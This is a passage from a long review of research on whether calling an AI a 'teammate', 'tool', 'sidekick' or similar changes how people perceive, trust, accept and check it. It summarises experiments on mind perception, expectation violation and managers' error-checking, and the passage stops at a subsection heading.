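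This study can't measure augmentation or synergy because neither the people nor the agent worked alone. It compares a machine partner with a human one, as the drone-crew experiments with a software pilot did.

### What the designs leave open

All of these experiments vary whether people have an AI, or whether their partner is an AI or a person. None compares the same AI built as a tool and as a teammate, and none varies what the researchers call it. Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was human until the work was over, although about 95 percent of those with an AI agent had worked it out.

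Both camps can therefore cite these results as support. Supporters of teaming can point out that one employee with AI matched a pair of colleagues, and that Ju and Aral's agent improved the text by working in a shared space as a colleague would. Shneiderman could answer that Procter & Gamble's employees were using a chat program, and chose what to ask it and what to keep. He could also note that Ju and Aral's participants did best when they gave their agent instructions and left out small talk. The benefit of dividing the work is consistent with both views, because teammates have distinct roles, and a person and a tool, such as a photographer and a camera, also do different parts of a job.

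A direct test would give the same routing software to two groups of coastguard operators. For one group, the software would send messages, explain its detours and propose changes during the search. For the other, it would show the same calculations as a map with several routes and sliders. A third group would search without the software, and in a fourth condition the software would choose the routes alone. Researchers could then measure augmentation and synergy for each design. Both designs would need the same neutral name, because operators who think of the software as a teammate may check its routes differently, whatever the screen looks like.

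## How the word "teammate" changes what people think of a machine

Researchers can test the effect of what a machine is called by describing the same machine in different ways and comparing what people then think of it. In some studies, people work with the machine. In others, called vignette studies, they read about an imagined situation and say how they would judge it or what they would do. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an early experiment of the first kind, in which what the machine was called made no measurable difference.

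### A team name and a shared evaluation

Social psychologists had two main explanations for why people come to feel like a team. The first is identity, meaning that someone has told them they are a team, perhaps by giving them a badge or a name. The second is interdependence, which in these experiments means that each member's result depends on how the whole group does. Nass and colleagues paired people with a computer and varied identity and interdependence separately.

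Fifty-six students ranked 12 objects, including a flashlight, a quart of water and a bottle of salt tablets, by their importance to someone stranded in a desert. Each student then exchanged views on every object with a computer and ranked them again. Half the students heard that they belonged to the "blue team" and that their teammate was the "blue computer". The others were "blue individuals" working with a green computer. In each group, half heard that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half that their evaluation would depend only on their own work.

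The computer gave every student the same information. Its ranking differed from each student's by the same amount, because the experimenters based it on the student's own. If a student ranked an object second, for example, the computer ranked it fifth.

Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team with the computer. They thought its information was better and friendlier, though the text was identical, and they moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The team name and the word "teammate" had no significant effect on any of these measures, even for students who expected a shared evaluation.

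Nass and colleagues argued that the size of their experiment did not explain why they found no effect of the name. Their statistics do make a large effect unlikely, but a comparison of two groups of 28 students could easily miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect of the shared evaluation may have a less social explanation, since a student whose grade depends on the computer has a practical reason to read its arguments carefully. That would explain why students moved toward the computer's ranking, but it would hardly explain why they found the computer friendlier.

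Doing something together may also create a team feeling. In 2019, Walliser and colleagues studied team structure and team-building with autonomous agents. In research of this kind, playing a cooperative game unrelated to the job has improved how well people and machines perform together. Such a game gives people experience of the machine as well as a new idea of what it is, so the improvement is only weak evidence about the effect of the word "teammate". If the coastguard wanted its operators to think of the routing agent as a teammate, judging each search as a joint result might work better than renaming the software.

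### Attributing a mind

Later researchers asked how a name might change people's beliefs about the machine, and many of them measured mind perception. This is the extent to which people attribute mental abilities to something, whether or not it has them. An influential 2007 account divides these abilities into agency, such as planning and acting, and conscious experience, such as feeling pain or joy. An operator might readily believe that the routing agent pursues a goal but not that the storm frightens it. Mind perception also differs from trust in a machine's reliability, since people can rely completely on a grammar checker without thinking it wants anything.

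In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues tested whether a description could change these beliefs. They recruited 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The first video presented language models as machines that predict the next word. The second presented them as tools and gave tips for using them. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who cares about you. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how capable language models were of 40 things, such as doing computations and getting hungry.

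| Video | Average rating of mental abilities |
|---|---|
| None | 2.89 |
| Machine | 2.80 |
| Tool | 2.90 |
| Companion | 3.37 |

The companion video raised the ratings, and the other two had no reliable effect. Some of the increase came from five abilities that the companion video mentioned, such as understanding how others feel. But ratings of the other 35 abilities also rose, from 2.66 to 3.05, so people inferred more than they had been told.

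A video that calls a language model a caring friend is a much stronger message than the single word "teammate", so the word alone would probably have less effect. Shneiderman advises talking about tools, but people who watched the tool video attributed about as much of a mind to language models as people who watched no video. Calling a machine a tool may avoid encouraging the belief that it has a mind, but this experiment provides no evidence that it corrects the belief in people who already hold it.

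*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four vignette experiments with 2,702 people. Describing an AI as sentient, or able to feel, led people to see it as having more of a mind than describing it as autonomous did. "Teammate" could suggest either quality. An engineer may use the word to mean that a machine can act by itself, while a listener may take it to mean that the machine cares how the work turns out.

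### Tool, support and teammate

The most detailed work on the word itself is *What's in a Name?*, in which Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026) report three studies. They expected the word "teammate" to make an AI seem to have more of a mind, and this to make people more willing to accept it. They measured acceptance with a standard questionnaire about whether people find a technology useful and easy to use, and whether they intend to use it. They also measured cognitive trust and affective (emotional) trust.

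Study 1 surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Each employee thought of one AI and rated how much it was a tool, a support and a teammate. Employees who saw their AI more as a teammate attributed more agency and conscious experience to it, and these links were stronger than those for "tool". Employees who attributed more agency to their AI also found it more useful and easier to use, and those who attributed more conscious experience to it had more affective trust in it.

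Study 1 was a survey, so it cannot show that seeing an AI as a teammate caused any of this. An employee may start to think of a program as a colleague because they have found it useful for a year.

In Study 2, 485 students read that a newcomer, either a person or an AI, had joined their team as a "teammate" or a "support". The researchers used "support" because people don't usually call a human colleague a tool. On a seven-point scale, students gave the AI an average agency rating of 4.35 when it was called a support and 4.68 when it was called a teammate. The difference of 0.33 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .062, 95 percent confidence interval -0.01 to 0.67). The label did not significantly change how much conscious experience students attributed to the AI, and it made no difference to their view of the human newcomer.

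The researchers suggested that people have firm ideas about what another person can do but are less sure about an AI, so a label has more influence on how they see the AI. Even so, the label's effect was small compared with the difference between ratings of a person and a machine. Students rated the human newcomer's agency at 5.87 and the AI's at 4.52, and the word "teammate" closed about a quarter of that gap. The gap in ratings of conscious experience was much wider, 5.91 against 2.65.

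Study 3 compared "teammate" with "tool" for an AI only, with 505 students. This time the "teammate" label clearly raised ratings of both agency and conscious experience. The researchers thought the contrast was stronger than with "support" because "support" already suggests some collaboration.

They therefore proposed "support" or "assistant" as a name that might bring some of the benefits of "teammate" with less risk. This is plausible, but neither experiment compared "support" with "tool", and the students in Study 2 and Study 3 answered about different sets of scenarios. A direct comparison of all three labels would be a better basis for the advice.

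### Two effects in opposite directions

In Study 3, the label seemed to affect acceptance in two ways, one of them through perceived agency. Students who read "teammate" attributed more agency to the AI, and students who attributed more agency to it rated it as more useful, easier to interact with and more attractive to work with. Researchers call this an indirect effect, and they estimate its size by multiplying the label's effect on perceived agency by the strength of the link between perceived agency and the outcome. In Study 2, for example, the label raised perceived agency by 0.33 points, and each extra point of agency went with a usefulness rating a little over a third of a point higher, so the indirect effect was 0.12.

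The direct effect is the difference that remains between the two labels after the analysis accounts for mind perception. In Study 3, a student who read "teammate" would on average rate the AI lower on all three outcomes than a student who read "tool" and attributed the same amount of mind to it.

| Outcome | Effect through perceived agency | Direct effect of "teammate" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | -0.27 | -0.17 |
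| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | -0.42 | -0.33 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | -0.35 | -0.22 |

The sums only roughly indicate the overall result because they leave out any effect through conscious experience, which was also in the researchers' model. For two of the three outcomes, the label had no significant relationship with acceptance until the analysis accounted for mind perception. The label may have attracted people in one way and put them off in another, so a manager who only compared the two groups might conclude that it hardly mattered.

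Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson did not measure why the word put people off, but they suggested that it might make people feel threatened or insecure about their jobs. They cited *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), which reports two studies of how the presentation of an AI teammate affects people's acceptance of it. According to Harris-Watson and colleagues, that work found that calling an AI a teammate can cause discomfort.

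The wording of the questions may also have contributed. The questions in Study 2 contained the label, so students rated whether they would find "the teammate" flexible to interact with. Study 3 used the same measures. People may agree more readily that a tool is useful and easy to handle, because tools are meant to be both.

The division into direct and indirect effects is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign how much agency students perceived. A student who is enthusiastic about technology may rate an AI highly on both agency and usefulness, whatever its label. If so, the calculation overstates how much perceived agency increases acceptance, which makes the indirect effect too positive and the direct effect too negative. The researchers noted that the negative direct effect did not appear consistently across their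 studies. The rise in perceived mind is a firmer finding because it follows directly from the random assignment.

### Being told and coming to believe

An organisation can present a machine as an "AI teammate", but its employees form their own view of it. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson called these role presentation and role perception, and argued that researchers and managers often confuse them. In their survey, employees who perceived an AI as a teammate tended to accept it more, but presenting it as a teammate had mixed results in their experiments. A company that read only the survey might expect the same benefits from renaming its software.

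Calling an AI a teammate may not change how people think of it. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked people to imagine a working day in recruitment or science with the help of an AI. They described the AI as a teammate to some and a tool to others. Participants then rated it on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), and both groups thought of it mainly as a tool. Among the 150 people in the analysis, the average rating was 28 for those who had read about a tool and 31 for those who had read about a teammate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

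Hoffmann and colleagues then ignored the descriptions and compared people by how they perceived the AI. Those who saw it more as a teammate reported a much stronger sense of belonging together with it. The correlation was 0.80, which is very high for a study of opinions, but some of it probably comes from using nearly the same question to measure both things. The researchers measured whether participants saw the AI as a teammate by whether they agreed that they and the AI formed "a social unit", and measured cohesion by whether they agreed that they had a good relationship with it. They described the analysis as exploratory because their hypotheses differed from the ones they had registered in advance.

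Shank, Bowen and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Are Perceived as Better, But Weaker, Than Artificial Intelligence*, found that placing humans, AIs and computer systems on a team made no difference to how good or powerful they seemed. This resembles the blue team result, where membership alone did not change how people saw the computer. However, being on a team made human roles seem more active.

The best evidence that the label can change what people think of a machine comes from an experiment in which they used it. In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) had 778 people work in real time with a commercial language model on a task where they depended on one another. The researchers introduced the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate. Those who met it as a teammate trusted it more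 and expressed more positive feeling in their messages to it. Participants' earlier experience with AI also predicted what they thought of it, so the label was not the only influence.

The results may differ because the language model could behave like a teammate. It answered participants, who needed its answers, while Hoffmann's participants had only a description. Nass and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, that a team identity might work only when it leads people to feel interdependent. Their data did not support it, since the team name had no additional effect on students who shared an evaluation with the computer, but each of their four groups had only about 14 students. An experiment with hundreds of people could test this by varying both the label and the interdependence.

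Higher trust helps if the machine deserves it, but it could also lead people to check the machine's work less carefully, an effect other experiments have measured. In January 2026, Harris-Watson said in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* that organisations probably use the term because they expect it to improve cooperation, and that "research has not shown that yet". The 778-person experiment is consistent with her statement, since people may trust a machine more without cooperating with it any better.

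### What people want from a machine colleague

People judge one another largely by warmth, meaning whether someone seems friendly and well-intentioned, and by competence. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues tested whether the same two judgments predict how willing people are to accept an AI teammate in *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (2023). They used a video vignette and laboratory teams in which a hidden person played the AI (the Wizard of Oz method). Both warmth and competence predicted acceptance.

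Harris-Watson told Purdue University that people who must choose generally prefer a likable colleague to a competent one, but that competence matters more when the colleague is an AI.

Georganta's *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* reports a compatible result from 127 people who read about a new member of an imaginary team. They had less affective trust in an AI newcomer than in a human one, meaning they were less willing to feel that it cared about them. Their cognitive trust, or belief that the newcomer could do its job, did not differ. The students in Study 2 made a similar distinction when they gave the AI a middling score for agency and a very low one for conscious experience.

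The word "teammate" may be a problem because, between people, it suggests goodwill as well as ability. Goodwill is the quality people are least ready to see in a machine, and they seem to value it less there than in a person. An operator deciding whether to accept the routing agent probably wants to know how often its detours are good. She could judge that better from a list of its last 50 routes, showing which ones other operators rejected, than from any name.

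### What a short description can show

Most of these findings come from people who read a short description of a machine, called a vignette, and judged the machine without ever using it. Every participant reads the same text except for a word or two, so any difference between the groups must come from those words or from chance. The effect of the word is harder to isolate in a real office, where the AI that managers call a teammate is often newer and better than the one they call a tool, and its users may have volunteered to try it.

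The drawback of a brief description is that participants have nothing else to judge by. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson suggested that it may therefore show the largest effect a label could have. After a month with the routing agent, an operator has seen good routes and bad ones, and has much more than the name to judge it by. However, the one large experiment with live interaction found that the label raised trust, and repeated use could strengthen a first impression if people mainly notice what fits it. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether the label's effect fades or grows with use.

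Vignettes also measure what people say they would do. The students in Study 3 rated how much they intended to interact with a hypothetical AI for a team they did not belong to. Intentions partly predict use, but employees often have to use whatever their employer has bought.

Students are reasonable subjects for testing whether a word can change perceived agency, since nothing suggests that this depends on having a job. Discomfort caused by a threat to one's job is hard to measure in students, because someone who has spent 20 years reading weather charts has more to lose from a machine "teammate" than a 20-year-old who imagines working with one for course credit. If that threat is what lowers acceptance, studies of students may understate the harm.

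Many students were also not reading carefully. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson removed 391 of the 876 students in Study 2 and 445 of the 950 in Study 3, mostly for failing checks on attention or understanding. Chen and colleagues removed only 19 of 489 paid participants. Excluding careless readers makes a label's effect easier to detect, but the results then describe people who noticed the label. Many employees may not notice the word if it appears once in an email about new software. Removing so many people could also unbalance the two groups if one label made the checks easier to pass than the other.

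## Metaphors and the expectations they set

"Teammate", "tool", "copilot" and "assistant" are all metaphors. Each compares a machine with something familiar, so people can guess what it will do before they use it. Researchers call it an expectation violation when the system behaves differently from what its description led people to expect. These violations can be pleasant or unpleasant.

### Assimilation and contrast

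Suppose the coastguard introduces the routing agent as an "expert navigator". The operator expects nine good routes out of ten but gets seven in the first week. Assimilation theory predicts that her judgment will move toward her expectation, so she may excuse the bad routes as hard cases and rate the agent as if eight had been good. Contrast theory predicts that her judgment will move away from her expectation, so she may be disappointed and rate the agent as if only six had been good.

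The theories also make opposite predictions about modest descriptions. If the coastguard had called the same agent a "trainee", the operator might have expected five good routes. Assimilation would then lower her opinion of the seven good routes she got, and contrast would raise it.

Earlier research gave some support to both theories. People who read a favourable review of an interactive system before using it rated it higher than people who read an unfavourable one, as assimilation predicts. But some users of the voice assistant Alexa found its hidden jokes, came to expect more of it, and were disappointed when they reached its limits.

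### The toddler and the travel executive

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the two theories against each other in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. To find metaphors that differed in warmth and competence, they collected 50 ratings of each candidate from online workers, on scales from 1 to 5, and chose four. Raters saw a "trained professional travel assistant" as warm and competent, a "shrewd travel executive" as competent but cold, a "toddler" as warm but not competent, and an "inexperienced teenager" as neither.

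In the first study, 140 Americans planned a holiday by text chat with what they believed was a bot. They chose between New York, Berlin and Paris, then picked a hotel and flights to and from Montreal. Beforehand, the researchers told most of them that the bot resembled one of the four characters, and told a control group nothing. Participants said how usable and warm they expected the bot to be before the chat, and answered similar questions afterwards.

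One of five customer-support workers played the bot, without knowing which metaphor the participant had seen. The workers kept their messages neutral, searched a fixed list of hotels and flights, and said so when they lacked an answer. The bot therefore had a person's command of language but limited knowledge, and it was equally capable under every metaphor. The researchers excluded 13 participants who suspected, usually because of a typo or a slow reply, that the bot was human.

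| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People who saw no metaphor expected a usability of 2.99, and the high-competence metaphors barely changed expectations. The low-competence metaphors lowered expectations, and the participants who saw them then liked the bot better on every measure. The words in the chats did not differ significantly between the groups, so the metaphors probably mattered more than anything in the conversations.

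Khadpe and colleagues concluded that people judge a bot's competence by contrast with what its description led them to expect, and that they rate it lower when it falls short of a competent description. The ratings support the first claim better than the second. Usability ratings rose after the chat in both groups, by 1.61 points for the low-competence metaphors and by 0.48 for the high-competence ones. Even the bot described as a travel executive did better than people had expected, though by less than the one described as a toddler. The experiment shows the benefit of a large pleasant surprise but little about the effect of real disappointment, partly because the bot seldom failed at its main job.

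A second study, with 120 people, added three metaphors between the toddler and the professional. Average willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the professional. The researchers described a steady decline as the metaphors implied more competence, but only the toddler differed significantly from the others. Participants may have enjoyed the absurdity of a toddler who books flights, and that appeal would not carry over to a search and rescue center.

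### Attracting users and keeping them

Modest descriptions work well, but companies avoid them, probably because they make people less likely to try a bot. In a third study by Khadpe and colleagues, 80 people read about a bot without using it and rated how likely they were to try it. The average rating was 3.35 when the bot was described as a professional, 2.55 as an executive, 1.63 as a toddler and 1.38 as a teenager.

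Before people use a machine, its description is nearly all they know about it, so a description that suggests competence makes the machine look worth trying. Once they have used it, they judge their experience against that description. The same description can therefore attract users and later lower their opinion of the machine. The researchers paid people to use the machine described as a toddler, and those people rated it highly, but few of them would have chosen it from a list. The statistics published for the second and third studies also imply more participants than the paper reports, so the exact figures call for some caution.

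The researchers suggested ways to get both benefits. A company could advertise the bot as a professional, then have it introduce itself as a trainee. The researchers did not test this, and some customers might feel cheated.

Warmth worked differently. Participants expected more warmth from bots with warm metaphors than from those with cold ones (3.53 against 2.71), but after the chat they rated the cold bots almost as warm (3.50 against 3.64). Even so, participants given a warm metaphor were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85). Their conversations were also longer, averaging 101 words against 82, and took about four minutes more. The warm metaphors had no significant effect on whether participants wanted to keep using the bot.

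Khadpe and colleagues called this partial support for assimilation. The warm description may have made people more willing to explore at the start, and asking more questions may have helped them get more out of the bot. But participants found the bot about as warm as described, so we can't tell how people would react if a machine described as caring turned out to be indifferent.

### What people expect of a teammate

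Khadpe and colleagues did not rate the word "teammate", but it probably suggests both warmth and the competence to do one's share. If so, their results predict that the implied warmth would make the operator readier to work with the routing agent, but the implied competence would make her harder to please. The word is also vague about how much competence to expect, because a recruit and a twenty-year veteran are both teammates. Calling the agent a "new teammate, still in training" might keep most of the warmth while lowering her expectations of its competence.

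A general rating of competence doesn't show which abilities people have in mind. To find out, McNeese, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 213 players of multiplayer online games and interviewed 20 for *'An Ideal Human'* (2021). The players had mixed feelings about AI teammates but were generally positive about working with them in future. They wanted an AI teammate to have the skills the game requires, share an understanding of the situation, communicate, and behave and perform like a person. Their attitudes to AI and their experience of working with other people affected how willing they were to team up with an AI. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of the field, reports these demanding expectations and notes that the same research also found that people often saw AI as a tool.

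The routing agent could easily meet the first of these expectations. It would do worse on the others, because it can send only a few kinds of message and can't tell when the operator is busy. Calling it a teammate might therefore lead her to notice what it lacks, whereas calling it a "route planner" would have drawn her attention to its routes.

Even a machine built to cooperate may need more than skill at the task to be a good teammate. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with an AI model trained to play well with partners it had never met. The players found it a frustrating teammate.

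Professional users can be as demanding as players. Panchanadikar and Freeman (2026), in *A Potential Teammate?*, interviewed 15 independent game developers who had used generative AI in their work and asked what job title they would give it. Independent developers often work in teams of fewer than five, where each person does several jobs. The interviewees thought the AI lacked the independence and interdependence of a teammate, and wanted it to complement their creative work without imitating it. The interviews took place between April and July 2024, before agents that work alone for hours became common, so the complaint about independence may be more out of date than the one about interdependence.

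The National Academies committee thought that designers could use the word "teammate" without raising some of these expectations. It held that a teammate can be under human control, since control depends on the mission, and that giving an AI humanlike features is misleading. This is sensible guidance for designers, who can read the definition, but an operator who sees the word on a screen will probably interpret it from her experience of human colleagues.

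Language models could change these results in either direction. In the 2020 study, hidden workers stood in for a future machine that could converse as well as a person. People who now use such machines every day have their own expectations, which a metaphor might change less. In the 778-person experiment by Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, people who worked with a live language model trusted it more when the researchers called it a teammate, which looks more like assimilation than contrast. However, that experiment compared "teammate" with "tool" and measured trust, whereas Khadpe and colleagues compared degrees of promised competence and asked about future use. An experiment that described a current model as a toddler, graduate or professional would allow a fairer comparison.

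### The sidekick

Shneiderman's preferred metaphors, such as the tele-bot and the active appliance, describe equipment. Other designers have looked for something between equipment and a colleague. In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) called the debate "quite sterile" for people who have to build systems and proposed the sidekick as a metaphor. Their examples include Batman's butler Alfred, his partner Robin, and Chewbacca from *Star Wars*. Each does some of the work and makes the rest easier for the hero.

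The user of a sidekick should expect help that suits her habits, comes before she asks for it and stays out of her way. She also remains in control and can turn the automated help off. Bruni and colleagues applied these ideas to three defense prototypes, each named after a character:

- ALFRED searches hundreds of thousands of documents for Army intelligence analysts, and changes its recommendations as an analyst's work progresses.
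- CHEWBACCA shows junior Navy aircraft mechanics step-by-step instructions in augmented reality glasses.
- MAVERICK processes and displays the output of missile defense simulations so that analysts can find patterns in it.

A sidekick is a loyal character who ranks below the hero, so the name probably suggests high warmth and moderate competence, which might suit the pattern that Khadpe and colleagues found. Bruni and colleagues did not test this or report a comparison between a sidekick and the same software under another name. Two of the three researchers worked for Aptima, which holds "Sidekick" as a trademark.

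The metaphor is most misleading in suggesting that the machine knows its user well. Robin knows Batman from years of shared danger, while ALFRED has only a record of its user's clicks. It treats every interaction as feedback, including marking a document to read later. If an analyst marks a report because she suspects it is false, ALFRED might learn to find her more reports like it.

Staying out of the way can also be dangerous, as Bainbridge's example of a controller that hides a fault showed. Bruni and colleagues' six design principles require a sidekick to be open about its information and limits, but none requires it to object to the hero's plan. If a routing agent had learned that its operator always rejects routes through a narrow channel, it might stop proposing them, even on the night when the boat had drifted there.

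### The animal handler

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, starts with the person's role. He proposes that people who work with autonomous and opaque AI in medicine and war think of themselves as its "handlers", as if it were a dog, instead of its "users" or "deployers". Working dogs came up earlier in the argument about who can belong to a team, but here the question is what a handler would expect.

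She would expect to train with the system and learn its strengths and weaknesses, because a short list of dos and don'ts isn't enough when a mistake can kill someone. She would expect it to surprise her sometimes. Wood defines AI as a system that adapts to its surroundings without enough knowledge or resources, so he thinks some unpredictability will always remain. She would also expect to answer for what it does, which Wood argues makes responsibility clear and traceable.

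The metaphor also needs an account of trust, which Wood takes from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. They separate performance trust, the belief that something is reliable and capable, from moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. This distinction resembles the one between competence and warmth. Wood's example is a targeting system that finds enemy vehicles reliably but does not account for nearby civilians, and so deserves only performance trust. Trust also depends on the job. An army unit at war might trust a lethal drone that peacekeepers would consider untrustworthy.

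Wood accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways and offers the analogy as a starting point to adjust. One difference that matters for expectations is that a machine can change much faster. A dog is much the same from one day to the next, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and the players in Marvin's game lost money after such an update. A dog also shows when it is tired or unsure, while an image classifier may give a wrong answer in the same format as a right one, so a handler who relies on reading her partner would have no cue that the answer was wrong.

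Responsibility may also be harder to trace than the metaphor implies. Some dog handlers train their own animals, but a drone operator receives software that a company trained on data she has never seen. She can answer for deploying the drone, but not for most of what its software learned. Wood hopes that people will eventually regard such systems as collaborators, so his metaphor is partly a way to move toward calling them "teammates" while keeping the person's duties.

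### Horse and rider

*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), a NASA report, begins with a cyclist who is late for an appointment and has to cross a crowded wooded park. He can't read his map and steer at the same time, so he keeps stopping. A mounted policeman crossing the same park can look around because his horse won't walk into a tree. Through his seat and the reins, he can feel what the horse is doing.

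A rider can let a horse pick its path with a loose rein or direct it closely with a tight one. Flemisch and colleagues imagined a vehicle that works similarly, with a control stick that pushes back against the operator's hand. She would feel where the vehicle was heading and could take over by gripping the stick more firmly. If its path became uncertain, the vehicle would behave more cautiously, and if she fell unconscious, it would bring itself to a safe state. The approval button for the search drone allows one decision at a time, whereas the stick lets the person and the vehicle influence the path together.

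The horse metaphor is more informative than "teammate" or even "expert" because it suggests high competence at one thing and little at others. A rider expects a horse to avoid trees but not to know about the rider's appointments. This suits vehicles, and Flemisch and colleagues suggested that designers concentrate on the few situations and behaviors that matter most for a vehicle's safety and intended use, instead of pursuing humanlike intelligence. They also warned that horses need vigilance and substantial training, and that a vehicle below a minimum standard "could go lame or buck". Their report proposes a design approach but doesn't test it in an experiment.

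The comparison could do most harm by leading operators to expect the vehicle to look after itself. A horse is cautious because it can be hurt, and it may refuse to cross a bridge that feels wrong underfoot even though nobody taught it about bridges. A vehicle avoids only the hazards that its sensors can detect and its software can recognise. An operator who trusted it as she would a horse might look down at her map in unusual conditions, just when she should be watching.

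Many users would also lack the riding experience that the metaphor relies on. Flemisch and colleagues argued that people in almost any culture can understand a horse, but people who know what a horse is may still not know how a loose rein feels, and they suggested that readers ride a horse to grasp the idea. The operator of the search drone would be more like the driver of a horse cart, who, according to their report, loses the contact of seat and legs and has to work mainly through the reins. Her commands would also travel over a radio link that sometimes fails.

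## How employee and teammate labels change checking and reliance

What people call a machine could also affect how carefully they check its work. People rely on a machine when they act on its output. They over-rely on it when they act on output that is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject output that is right. Suppose the routing agent proposes 100 detours, 90 of them good. If the operator approves 4 of the 10 bad detours and rejects 9 of the 90 good ones, she over-relies on the agent 4 times and under-relies on it 9 times.

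The word "teammate" raised trust in the 778-person experiment by Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues. That extra trust would help people who tend to reject an AI agent's good answers and harm people who tend to accept its bad ones. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, and the surest way is to plant the errors in advance.

### Why a name could matter when the work is identical

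A manager who receives two identical budgets might check one less carefully because she thinks its author makes fewer mistakes, or because she expects just as many mistakes but thinks catching them is somebody else's job.

In that case she can check less without misjudging the author. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, models a worker who rationally decides how much work to give an AI and how much of its output to verify. The worker has to make the effort to verify, while the employer judges the result, so the worker may check less than the employer wants. In the model, small differences in how well people can verify lead to sharply different behaviour.

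Suppose the manager thinks there is a one in ten chance that a budget contains a serious error, and that she would spend three hours explaining and repairing it if she missed it. A check that always finds the error saves her 18 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes 10 minutes. If the budget came from an "AI employee" and she expects someone else to do half of the explaining and repairing, the check saves her only 9 minutes, and she may skip it.

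### ALEX-3 and Alex

Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, heard two human resources executives say at a conference that treating AI agents as real employees raised productivity, according to Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026). She studied the practice with three researchers from the Boston Consulting Group. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI employee as an agent that an organisation has given a standard role. Its example is an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. The agent matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay, but a human manager must approve every payment.

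They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the results of the 813 who passed an attention check.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from:

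- **AI tool.** The manager had used an AI tool to draft them, and had only recently started using it.
- **AI employee.** ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team six months ago as a direct report and appeared on the department's organizational chart.
- **Human employee.** Alex, a recent hire, had drafted them. Alex had also joined the team six months ago as a direct report and appeared on the chart.

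The main score, called F1, combined two measures. Recall is the share of planted errors a manager caught, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly. Recall is 8/20, or 0.40, and precision is 8/12, or 0.67. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.50. The managers' actual averages were close to these figures.

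Managers could then request that someone else review the documents. Nearly all did so when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested a review gained 3 tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost 3 if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

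### No average effect, and a large one in a subgroup

Across all managers, calling the AI an employee had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score was 0.48 for the tool, for ALEX-3 and for Alex.

Some managers may have missed the description, so the experiment may understate the label's effect. Afterwards, 76 percent of those who had read about a tool correctly identified what had drafted the documents, compared with 89 percent of those who had read about ALEX-3.

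The label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations listed AI agents on a chart. The table shows the results for managers who read about an AI tool, and how much the results differed for those who read about ALEX-3.

| Measure | Other managers, tool | Change with ALEX-3 | Managers with AI on the chart, tool | Change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.49 | +0.02 | 0.44 | -0.07 |
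| Share of errors caught (recall) | 42% | +2 points | 37% | -7 points |
| Asked for another review, with tickets at stake | 45% | -3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 62% | +1 point | 51% | -9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 12% | +2 points | 19% | +8 points |

For managers with AI on the chart, the label lowered the F1 score by about 16 percent and raised requests for review by about 44 percent. It barely changed either measure for the other managers.

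Matthew Kropp of BCG told Fortune that the extra requests amounted to "passing the buck" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). In an office, such requests would take up a colleague's time. But the tickets rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors, as the average manager had. Among managers with AI on the chart, those who read about ALEX-3 checked less well than those who read about a tool. They also made the right choice about asking roughly 17 percentage points more often, so many of them may have known they were checking less well.

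### How far to trust the subgroup

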